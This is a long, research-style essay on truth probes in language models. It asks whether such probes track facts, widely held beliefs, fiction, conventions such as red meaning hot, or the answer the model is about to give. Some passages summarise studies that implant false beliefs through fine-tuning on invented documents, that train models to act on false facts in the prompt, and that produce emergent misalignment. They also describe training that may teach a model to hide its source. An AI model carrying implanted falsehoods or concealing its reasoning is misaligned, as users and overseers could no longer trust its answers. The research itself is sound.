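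Modern texts mostly mention the aether to explain that it doesn't exist, so a probe that tracked what people accept today would give the aether claim a low score, just as a probe for truth would. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* concludes that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, and the comparison with Darwin's time doesn't rule this out.

Present-day misconceptions would make a better test. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested models on claims that psychologists have debunked but many people still believe, such as that handwriting reveals personality. The models endorsed these myths less than people do, so their answers separate truth from popular belief to some extent. A truth probe on the same myths could show whether their activations do too.

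Another option is to use a model that has never read a modern refutation. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models whose training text stops between 1875 and 1930. If a truth probe on one of the earlier models scored the aether claim as true, the score would probably reflect the accepted opinion of the time.

### A small lift and a large gap

Fine-tuning on a character raised the probe's truth scores for false claims accepted in the character's era by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen on the calibrated scale. In Llama, these claims ended up at 0.43, while true claims accepted at the time scored 0.86.

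Sturgeon and colleagues report a lift of 0.124 in Llama for Open Character Training. They give the same number for the difference between accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 30, so it may not measure quite the same thing as the 0.05.

The largest lift, 0.28, came from training on bad medical advice. This caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples behaves badly in many unrelated areas. The lift was for false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, not for old scientific theories. The lift for ordinary factual falsehoods was only 0.01. The result mainly shows that training can move a truth probe much further than role-play did.

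Sturgeon and colleagues also report much larger numbers, which describe a gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{change in accepted falsehoods} - \text{change in rejected falsehoods}$$

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.93 after fine-tuning on a character and +0.86 with a prompt. It was positive for all 15 characters with both methods.

A gap can be large even if accepted falsehoods don't rise at all. At layer 30, for example, the prompt lowered the raw scores of accepted falsehoods by 0.91 and those of rejected falsehoods by 1.88. The gap is $-0.91 - (-1.88) = 0.97$, although both kinds now look less true. Simple facts that hold in any era fell even more, by 2.38, so the general fall is probably an effect of the chat format and not a sign of disbelief. (These figures illustrate the arithmetic better than they measure belief, because at layer 30 Llama's probe could no longer tell true statements from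 false ones in chat format.)

The gap is also in raw units, while the lift is on the calibrated scale from 0 to 1. In the invented example, the two averages were 10 raw points apart. If fine-tuning raised accepted falsehoods by 0.5 raw points and lowered rejected ones by 0.43, the raw gap would be 0.93, but the calibrated lift would be only 0.05. The same gap on the calibrated scale would be 0.093.

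The results also depend on the scoring method. With probes retrained on each model and the calibrated scale, the gap after ordinary fine-tuning disappeared, while Open Character Training produced a gap of 0.201. With the original probe, the Open Character Training gap was only 0.04. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that this gap reflects a real change in represented truth, partly because 61% of it remained after they removed the "believed then" direction from the activations. But the 0.93 alone is poor evidence that fine-tuning made the model believe anything.

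In Llama, some of the gap doesn't depend on the particular character. With 32 biographical facts about the right person, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88. With facts mixed from the other characters, it was 0.67, and with encyclopaedia-style facts about unrelated topics, it was about a third of a point. In Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a gap.

### Does the model stand by the claim?

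A model may answer that the aether exists when playing Darwin but deny it as an assistant, so researchers need a way to decide which answer reflects what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Because the study keeps only questions that the assistant answers correctly, default belief and truth always agree in its data, and the study can't show which of them a probe detects.

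Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed a more demanding standard called belief depth. A model believes a claim deeply if it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it the same way as its existing knowledge. The researchers tested this by implanting false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They checked whether the model used this claim by asking it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge it, they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

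Prompts that argued for a false claim got the model to use it in tasks, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. Training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true worked better. The model mostly kept the resulting beliefs when challenged in debate, except when they contradicted basic knowledge. Asking more than one kind of question revealed an inconsistency in a model that had learned from such documents that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

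Ordinary truth probes scored most of the implanted facts as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. A researcher who relied on those probes alone would have overestimated how firmly the prompts had implanted them. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts changed the probe scores much less, probably because they described a character rather than arguing for particular claims.

In a smaller Llama model, Slocum and colleagues also looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They found one that worked for all but the most plausible falsehoods. But they point out that a difference in representation doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the invented documents used more words for surprise than normal web text.

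Sturgeon and colleagues borrowed two of these tests. They wrote one of the character's false beliefs into the conversation as the model's own statement, then either replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Reported lift | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
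| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment (other false claims) | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the challenge, a model fine-tuned as Darwin withdrew its claim about the aether and called the question "quite beyond my competence". It stayed in character, and the retreat could be part of the role, since the instructions for Darwin asked for modesty and for admitting uncertainty. But modesty can't fully explain why the fine-tuned models stood by 64.9% of the true statements accepted at the time, compared with 14.2% of the falsehoods accepted at the time and 0.5% of those rejected.

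The probe and the challenge test partly agreed. Fine-tuned models defended about 7% of the falsehoods they had accepted when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% when it was one standard deviation above. The two measures disagreed for emergent misalignment, where the models also defended ordinary factual falsehoods at high rates even though the probe scores for those falsehoods had barely changed. A model can therefore defend a claim because of a general tendency to stand by its answers.

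Behaviour is even harder to interpret when training targets it directly. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to act on any false fact in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The model dropped the false fact when challenged more often than models trained on documents about a single fact did.

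Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to see which words the middle layers' activations corresponded to. When the prompt contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often in the original model but not in the trained model, which suggests that the trained model wasn't internally marking the fact as false. A further round of training rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source. This raised several scores, but the researchers warn that it may only have taught the model not to mention the prompt.

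### Acknowledging a user's false belief

Someone can report a belief without sharing it. If a user says "I believe that red stars are hotter than blue stars" and asks "Do I believe that?", the correct answer is yes, even though blue stars are hotter. A model that answers no may still represent the physical fact correctly, but use it to answer whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it.

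Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, found that models confirmed users' true beliefs 92.1% of the time but their false ones only 54.4% of the time. They confirmed a third person's false beliefs ("Mary believes that…") 80.7% of the time. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a later version with 24 models. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, but for other people's beliefs their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. The newer models could evidently attribute false beliefs to other people, so their difficulty with users' false beliefs was not a general inability to separate belief from fact.

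In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the test on ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

Nguyen and Salim think the models check whether the claim is true when they should only report the user's attitude to it. The reversal fits this explanation, because someone who doubts a false claim is right, so checking the fact would not lead a model to contradict them. The models' written reasoning also fits. On false claims, they were correct 25.1% of the time when their reasoning checked the fact and 75.8% of the time otherwise.

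For "believe" and three similar expressions, the models' accuracy on false claims was 48.3% under the original instructions. It rose to 80.7% when the researchers told the models not to check facts, and fell to 37.2% when they told them to check facts. The models therefore already had most of the ability needed to answer correctly. The researchers didn't test closed models, which may behave differently.

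A similar confusion could affect questions about conventions. If a user asks which colour people associate with heat and the model answers "blue, because blue stars are hotter", the physics is right but the answer doesn't report the association. This isn't evidence that the model lacks a representation of the convention.

### From the aether to the tap

People who believed in the aether were wrong about how light travels. Marking hot taps red is a convention, so physics can't refute it. The truth probe's low score for the aether therefore doesn't predict how it would score "red means hot", which is true of most taps but false of stars.

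The results of the challenge test also mean something different here. The sentence "the red tap is the hot one" is usually true, so a model that abandons it after being told that experts disagree is too easily swayed. If the model keeps to the sentence, that shows it has learned the convention, but not what it represents as true of stars. Testing whether a claim affects related answers is more useful, because it could show whether the model also applies the convention to stars.

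The claim that red stars are hotter than blue ones is much closer to the aether claim because it is about nature. Sturgeon and colleagues' comparison applies directly if researchers pair the red star claim with another false claim about stars that fits no familiar association. But people believe the red star claim today, so it could appear in recent text without a correction.

Corrections may not be enough. When Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each invented document saying its content was false, the model still believed all but the least plausible claims. Explicitly training it to pretend that the claims were true did not implant them. A model could therefore be trained on many statements that red for hot is only a convention and still learn it as a fact. However, ordinary text repeats the convention far less intensively than 40,000 documents written to implant a single claim.

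## Fictional statements and claims that are neither true nor false

"Blue is a cold colour" is correct in a painting class, although blue paint is no colder than red paint. "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific" is correct about the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, although no such town exists. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* separates factuality, which is agreement with the real world, from contextual truthfulness, which is agreement with a context that may be fictional. Both sentences have the second without straightforwardly having the first. (The outdated theories that Sturgeon and colleagues tested are different, because the people who believed them meant them as descriptions of the real world.)

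A truth probe with only the categories "true" and "false" has no category for fictional statements that are neither. Its two scores always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. Scoring the sentence about Bikini Bottom as true groups it with statements about real places like Paris, but scoring it as false groups it with factual mistakes, even when the person saying it knows the cartoon.

### Which side fiction falls on

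Probes for factual truth also respond to truth within a story. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statement: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

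The probe's success was measured by how often a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one of the same kind. This measure doesn't compare the scores of fictional statements with those of factual ones. Suppose true facts score 5, false facts −5, correct statements about Frodo −1 and incorrect ones −3. The probe ranks the statements about Frodo correctly, but with a cut-off at 0 it classifies all of them as false. The result therefore shows that the model represents "correct in the story" partly as it represents "correct", but not that it represents Frodo as a real person.

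Ying and colleagues also found truth directions that work for only one kind of statement. They trained a probe on all the kinds together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until they had removed most of what the kinds share. Probes trained on what remained could still separate true from false fictional statements, but did little better than guessing on other kinds. So a model can have both a shared direction and a separate one. The same could hold for taps and stars, so finding a shared direction for them would not show that the model lacks separate ones.

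### A probe with three answers

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built a probe that can classify statements as true, false or neither. They reject three assumptions behind most earlier probes.

The paper rejects three assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line. The second is that a researcher's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered the name Bissau has no information either way. The third is that the last token encodes whether a statement is true. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is neither true nor false until "Latvia", and the model may not pass that information on to the full stop.

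They define the three categories by how much support a statement $\phi$ and its negation $\neg\phi$ get from the model's knowledge $K$:

- true, if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold
- false, if $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold
- neither, if both fall short

To train the probe, they start with labels for whole sentences and use a classifier to find the tokens that best separate true sentences from the rest. They keep the highest-scoring tokens in the part of the sentence that determines its label, such as "Latvia", and train a final linear classifier on them. They do the same for false sentences and for sentences that are neither, then combine the three scores into probabilities.

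A further step, conformal prediction, uses held-out statements to set how high a score must be for the probe to give a single label. The probe then outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The answer is confident if the set contains only "true" and uncertain if it contains both "true" and "false".

The test covered 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used roughly 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the statements that are neither true nor false, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated names that don't exist in the world or in fiction, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

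The two-way probes often confidently classified these statements as "true" or "false", even though conformal prediction allowed the probes to abstain. Asking the models directly did not solve the problem, because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often. The three-way probe did better and transferred better between subjects. Steering along its "true" direction raised the probability of correct words relative to random ones, with a standardised effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the difference of means.

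### Are truth and falsehood mirror images?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the cosine similarity between the "true" and "false" directions was above −1, the value for exact opposites, and was highest in their best probe. They conclude that the models represent truth and falsehood as related but distinct.

The third category could produce some of this by itself. Suppose a model had two activations, with true statements at $(1, 0)$, false ones at $(-1, 0)$ and invented ones at $(0, 1)$. Truth and falsehood are perfect mirror images here. But a "true against the rest" direction has to point away from the invented statements too. Using simple averages, the two directions are

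$$(1,0) - (-0.5,\, 0.5) = (1.5,\, -0.5) \quad \text{and} \quad (-1,0) - (0.5,\, 0.5) = (-1.5,\, -0.5)$$

and their cosine similarity is −0.8. The real probes use a different classifier, but it has to avoid the third group as well.

Ying and colleagues give another reason to be careful with angles between probes. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per token, but in their data the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. The other directions add noise to ordinary cosine similarity, which explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between kinds of statement. A version weighted toward the directions in which the data vary explained 98%.

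The evidence for a third signal is stronger than the evidence for asymmetry, since the probe could pick out the invented statements. But every "neither" statement contained made-up names, so the probe may detect unfamiliar names instead of a missing truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call the statements proxies for missing knowledge and recommend checking them against more natural examples.

"Neither" is the wrong category for most conventions. In a three-way probe, it is defined as the category for statements where the model has too little support for both the statement and its negation. Text contains plenty of support for "blue is a cold colour" and for Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific, so a probe that worked as intended might call both of them true.

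### Familiar fiction and invented names

Fictional places allow a better test because they appear in a model's training text although they don't exist. A follow-up experiment on 21 models, the largest with about 72 billion parameters, added fictional statements on the same three subjects. These statements covered towns such as Quahog, from the cartoon *Family Guy*, imaginary drugs and diseases, and words from invented languages such as Na'vi, from the film *Avatar*.

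The models' predictions confirm that some of this material was familiar. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave the key names a probability of 0.248 in true statements about cities, 0.182 in fictional ones and 0.021 in invented ones. For medicines, the averages for fictional and invented statements were much closer, at 0.064 and 0.034.

In the first part of the experiment, the prompt presented a list of fictional or invented statements as true, and the model then judged real ones. A retraction occurred when the model accepted a true statement without the list but no longer accepted it with the list. For cities, the median retraction rate was 51% to 53% with invented statements, depending on how the researchers generated the names. It was 27% with fictional statements, and 17% with only those that are correct in their stories. For word meanings, the median rates were 49% to 67% with invented statements,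 34% with fictional ones and 29% with only those correct in their stories.

Fiction therefore disturbed the models' answers much less than nonsense did. One explanation is that the models are more familiar with fiction. Another is that a long list of meaningless sentences, all presented as true, leads the models to treat "true" as having some special meaning in that prompt.

In the second part, without changing the models, the researchers relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the three-way probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer recognised. This count shows how far the boundary of "true" has to move to include the new statements. As a control, they used random activations that corresponded to no text. The table gives the share of previously recognised truths that the probe lost, pooled over all 21 models.

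| Added to "true" | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, names resembling real ones | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, names resembling fictional ones | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional, correct in the story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random activations | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The boundary hardly moved in any condition. Fictional statements were clearly less disruptive than invented ones only for medicines, where they were not much more familiar. For cities, where fictional statements were far more familiar, they were more disruptive. Random activations were about as disruptive as sentences. The models' answers therefore give good support to the claim that familiar fiction is more stable, but their activations give little.

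The size of the shift also depends on the probe. With a difference-of-means probe, random activations eliminated 40% to 79% of the recognised truths, depending on the subject. The researchers attribute this to the probe's reliance on group averages. The models' activations were the same for both probes, so we can infer little about the models from this result.

The activations for fictional statements were grouped about as tightly as those for invented ones, or slightly more tightly. A tight group can still lie close to the activations for true statements, so this doesn't show that the models represent fiction separately from fact.

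### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

Fantasy often describes events that could not happen, and models also represent this impossibility. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of event in *Is This Just Fantasy?*. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because "yesterday" isn't the kind of thing that can chill a drink.

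For each pair of categories, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in the critical word, subtracted the activations at the full stop of one sentence from those at the full stop of the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then tested each direction on pairs of sentences from other datasets, predicting that the sentence farther along the direction belonged to the first category.

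In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed the probability of the whole sentence, sometimes by a wide margin. They also worked on sentences designed to mislead. For example, "The laptop bought the teacher" has the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop", and research funded by a microscope sounds more scientific than research funded by a traveller but makes less sense. Results for smaller models were mixed.

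Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions emerged in a consistent order with increasing model size, layer depth and training. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also have trouble with the last distinction.

To compare the models with people, Lepori and colleagues used each sentence's position along three of the directions to predict how people would classify it. They also made predictions using only the sentence's probability. The table shows some predictions from Gemma-2-9B for the share of adults who would call an event possible.

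| Event | Adults who called it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions captured disagreement among people as well as clear cases. About half the participants thought staying awake for five days was possible, and the prediction from the directions was also in the middle. The direction between impossible and inconceivable correlated with how easily people could picture what a sentence described, which suggests that imagination may help separate the two.

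Steering gave weaker results. When Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards the inconceivable as it completed "Someone fixed the car with a", one likely completion was "smile". A smile would be an odd tool, but "with a smile" can also describe how someone fixed the car, so the sentence is ordinary English. On average, though, the text became more surprising as the steering target moved from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as expected.

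None of these categories fits a convention. A painter choosing a cold blue and a plumber marking a hot tap red are both ordinary, probable events. The directions might be more useful for stars, because a red star hotter than a blue one would break a physical law. If a model placed a sentence about such a star towards "impossible", that placement would differ from what many people believe, which is that red is the hotter colour.

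### From fiction to convention

Models that can keep Frodo apart from real people may not be able to keep "red means hot" apart from physics, because fiction has clues that conventions lack. Frodo, Mordor and Quahog seldom appear outside their stories, and the follow-up experiment deliberately excluded fictional names that overlapped with real ones, so a probe could recognise fiction from the names alone. "Blue is a cold colour" contains only ordinary words and has the same form as the physical claim "helium is a light gas".

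An explicit frame seems to matter. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations for factual and non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They scored how well a probe separated the two using

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

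where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the other one. A negative margin means that the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual.

The margin hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. But when the researchers replayed a conversation in which the model had supposedly praised the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god, the margin for questions on that topic became negative. Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, although it still answered 95% of general science questions correctly.

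The difference may also come from the role the model was playing, not only from how clearly the fiction was marked. In the conversation, the model appeared to have made the claims itself, while in the other case it had told a story at a user's request. Lampinen and colleagues think this role explains the change. A sentence like "blue is a cold colour" has no story around it and no role attached, so neither result predicts how a model would represent it.

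Their warm-up experiment used something closer to a convention. They told the model it was "opposite day", a children's game in which everyone says the reverse of what they mean, and gave two examples. The first probe's accuracy on general science questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. The probe had apparently learned to identify the answer the situation called for, which is normally the factual one. When the researchers included opposite-day questions in the training data, they found a direction that still matched the facts during the game.

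Players adopt the opposite day rule explicitly and drop it after a few minutes, whereas nobody announces the rule about taps. The experiment still shows that a probe meant to detect facts can instead track a shared practice, and that training examples where the practice and the facts conflict can correct the probe.

### Conventions already in the data

No dataset in these experiments has a category for cultural associations, such as red with heat or blue with sadness. Some statements in the datasets depend on other conventions. "Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay", from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's word meanings, is true only because English speakers use the two words that way. Ying and colleagues' sentence about boiling water describes a physical fact, but the number 100 comes from the Celsius scale. Statements about which country a city is in depend on borders that people have agreed on or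 fought over.

The researchers labelled all of these as true, which is reasonable because no physical fact contradicts them. A probe that classifies them correctly could be responding to the facts, to the conventions or to what people commonly write. In the follow-up experiment, six of the 21 models withdrew true statements whose political classification is disputed, such as one placing the village of Dededo in Guam, a US territory. Conventional claims may be more easily withdrawn, but the researchers identified such patterns by exploring groups of withdrawn statements, and rare names and technical terms were more common causes.

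Adding "Blue is a cold colour" to one of these datasets would not be enough to show whether models represent conventions as true, false or neither. A high score could mean that the probe recognises a correct description of a practice or that the model represents blue things as physically cold. Distinguishing these explanations requires plain sentences without fictional names, in which agreement with the convention and agreement with physics vary independently.

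## How to test whether a model keeps conventions apart from facts

A truth probe may give "red stars are hotter than blue stars" a high score even in a model that represents the physics correctly. The sentence fits the familiar pairing of red with heat, so the probe could be responding to the probability the model assigns to the wording, to how often people assert such things, or to the answer the model is about to give. In most training data, true sentences are also likely, widely asserted and expected. Researchers have argued since 2023 about which of these properties truth probes detect, and their arguments are useful for working out what a test of conventions needs.

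### Likely sentences and common beliefs

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes detect only how likely a text is. They trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text to distinguish those ending in the most likely next token from those ending in the 100th most likely. These probes did well on statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", where truth correlated at .95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. For the negated versions the correlation was −.89, and the probes did worse than chance on data like this. The reversal makes sense because a model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that classifies both the original and negated statements correctly must detect something other than likelihood.

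This control doesn't separate truth from common belief. Hardly anyone writes "Paris is not in Japan", but almost everyone believes it.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, revisit their earlier argument that language models still had no lie detector. They had tested a probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained on statements without negations. On common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements, even after they trained it on some other negations. Researchers can fix that by adding negations to the training data, but they can only use statements with settled answers. For those statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, or being both true and believed by most Westerners. A method by Burns and colleagues avoids labels by looking for a direction that gives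 a statement and its negation opposite values. That doesn't separate truth from such properties either, because what most Westerners believe also roughly satisfies this condition.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the failures with negation to weaker models rather than to the probes. It tested only whether probes trained on plain statements beat chance on negated ones. They did so for none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes ranked true statements above false ones 50% to 58% of the time, compared with 100% in the trained model, so the probes did not create the structure they found. These results answer the objection about negation but not the one about common belief, since a capable model could also consistently represent what most people accept.

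Training a probe on popular misconceptions isn't enough by itself. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) tested a probe trained on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that invite such misconceptions. The probe beat asking the model by nearly 20 percentage points on that dataset, but did about 10 points worse than asking on other datasets. A probe trained only on sentences about red and blue stars might likewise learn the peculiarities of those sentences.

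Familiar wording can also affect how well a probe works. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, changed their word order or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the results were with perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives each of the $N$ tokens after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes ranked at least 96% of pairs correctly on the original simple statements, but true and false became harder to separate as perplexity rose. This happened even though the researchers retrained the probes on the altered sentences, and even for questions that the model answered correctly. So a true sentence that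 goes against a convention might get a middling score just because its wording is unusual.

### Why a convention could look true

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how truth directions arise, and a reason to expect trouble with conventions. It starts from the observation that falsehoods cluster. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked as false 2.09% of the events they were certain about. If falsehoods were distributed at random, both events would be false in about 0.044% of pairs from the same article, but the actual figure was 0.09%. A model that tracks whether a text has been true so far can therefore predict the rest of it slightly better.

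The researchers then trained a one-layer model on short sequences made of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. The layer learned to compare the attribute it had memorised for a subject with the one in the text. With all the weights set to 1, the comparison leaves

$$-e_x + e_{x^*} + u_{y^*} - u_y$$

where $x$ is the subject, $y$ is the attribute in the text, $y^*$ is the attribute memorised for $x$, and $x^*$ is the subject memorised for $y$. Each term is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, unless two terms refer to the same item. For a correct pair, everything cancels and the length is 0. For an incorrect pair, four separate terms remain and the length is 2. The model then rescales its activations to a fixed length, which makes the difference visible to a linear probe and makes the model more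 confident about the next attribute after a true pair.

This mechanism does not depend on the physical world. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the "true" attribute in the toy data is just the one usually paired with a subject. A model that had memorised "cold" for "blue" would presumably show the same cancellation for "blue is cold" as for "Paris is in France".

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports a related result from synthetic data, in which probes separated true from false better when the truthful speakers formed a cluster. On this account, a model would also group painting teachers' remarks about cold blues with true statements, because painting teachers are generally reliable about painting. It would do the same with astronomers' sentences about stars. Neither experiment can show what happens when the two kinds of statement conflict, because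 the toy model gives each subject only one correct attribute, while "red" goes with "hot" in some texts and with "cooler" in others.

### Is the probe detecting the coming answer?

If a probe only picks up the answer that a model is about to give, researchers could get the same information by asking the model. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probing with asking in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were always more accurate, by less than a point for GPT-J on yes-or-no search questions (62.5% against 61.8%) and by about 20 points on a set of factual claims (71.0% against 50.4%). Much of this advantage came from better calibration, meaning that the probes' confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The probe and the model were rarely both highly confident in opposite answers, except on the factual claims.

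*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) describes a case in which apparently hidden knowledge was mostly visible in the model's output scores. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered YES all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A linear probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones about 96% of the time, and the gap between the model's output scores for YES and NO did so 89% of the time. The scores always favoured YES, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid, so moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over the output scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .076 in this model and only .008 in one with 8 billion parameters.

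Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, go further and argue that such directions follow the probability of the model's own answers. They trained probes to pick out correct answers, using different sets of questions. Probes trained on questions where the model already preferred the correct answer beat a baseline that picks the answer whose words the model gives the highest probability. Probes trained on questions where the model preferred a wrong answer fell below that baseline, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. They trained other probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model gave the higher probability. In Qwen2.5-7B, such a probe chose the correct answer to 78% of science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline.

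This result can also be interpreted more favorably for truth probes. The more probable of two wrong answers is often the more sensible one, so a probe could learn something about truth from ranking them. The reversal after training on the model's mistakes is harder to explain that way.

*Not One Belief* (2026) describes a way to study this over a conversation. The researchers fitted a truth probe at the first turn, froze it, and followed its scores after the user spoke again. If the facts stayed the same but such a probe's scores changed whenever the model changed its answer, the probe would be tracking the answer.

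If probes mostly detect a model's answers, they should classify statements about star temperature correctly, since current models answer correctly that blue stars are hotter than red ones. A low probe score for "red stars are hotter" would then show little beyond the model's answer, and not that the model represents the convention that red means hot separately from the physical fact.

Some evidence favors probes over a model's confidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looked only at the half of the statements that each model was most confident about. On Marks and Tegmark's statements, a logistic-regression probe was more informative than the model's confidence in all fifteen models, and a difference-of-means probe was more informative in eleven. On other datasets, the probes added little.

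*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. Choosing answers with a direction computed from fifty labelled examples was up to 32 points more accurate than choosing them by the probability of their words, and 38 to 52 points more accurate on *TruthfulQA*. But that probability depends on an answer's phrasing as well as its content, so it is an easier baseline to beat than the direct YES–NO comparison. The gains also required separate examples for different kinds of task, because a direction computed from factual questions did not transfer to *TruthfulQA*.

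*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can't learn to distinguish the truth from a model's output if the two match in every training example. A new probe trained on a mixture of contexts recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. The same applies to a probe trained only on sentences where convention and physical fact agree.

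Ying and colleagues make a similar argument, but one of their tests shows the argument's limits. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that true statements went against what the user expected and counted as lies. A probe for factual truth alone should score close to 0 on this test, and a probe for the user's expectations close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, including this one. That probe can't have been detecting factual truth alone, because the labels in this test count false statements as honest.

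### When a state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means the readings are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence means they fit together logically and don't depend on phrasing, so "a blue star is hotter than a red star" and "a red star is cooler than a blue star" should get about the same score. Uniformity means the same method works for stars, cities and arithmetic. Use means the model uses the state to produce its output, so changing the state should change the answers as a changed belief would.

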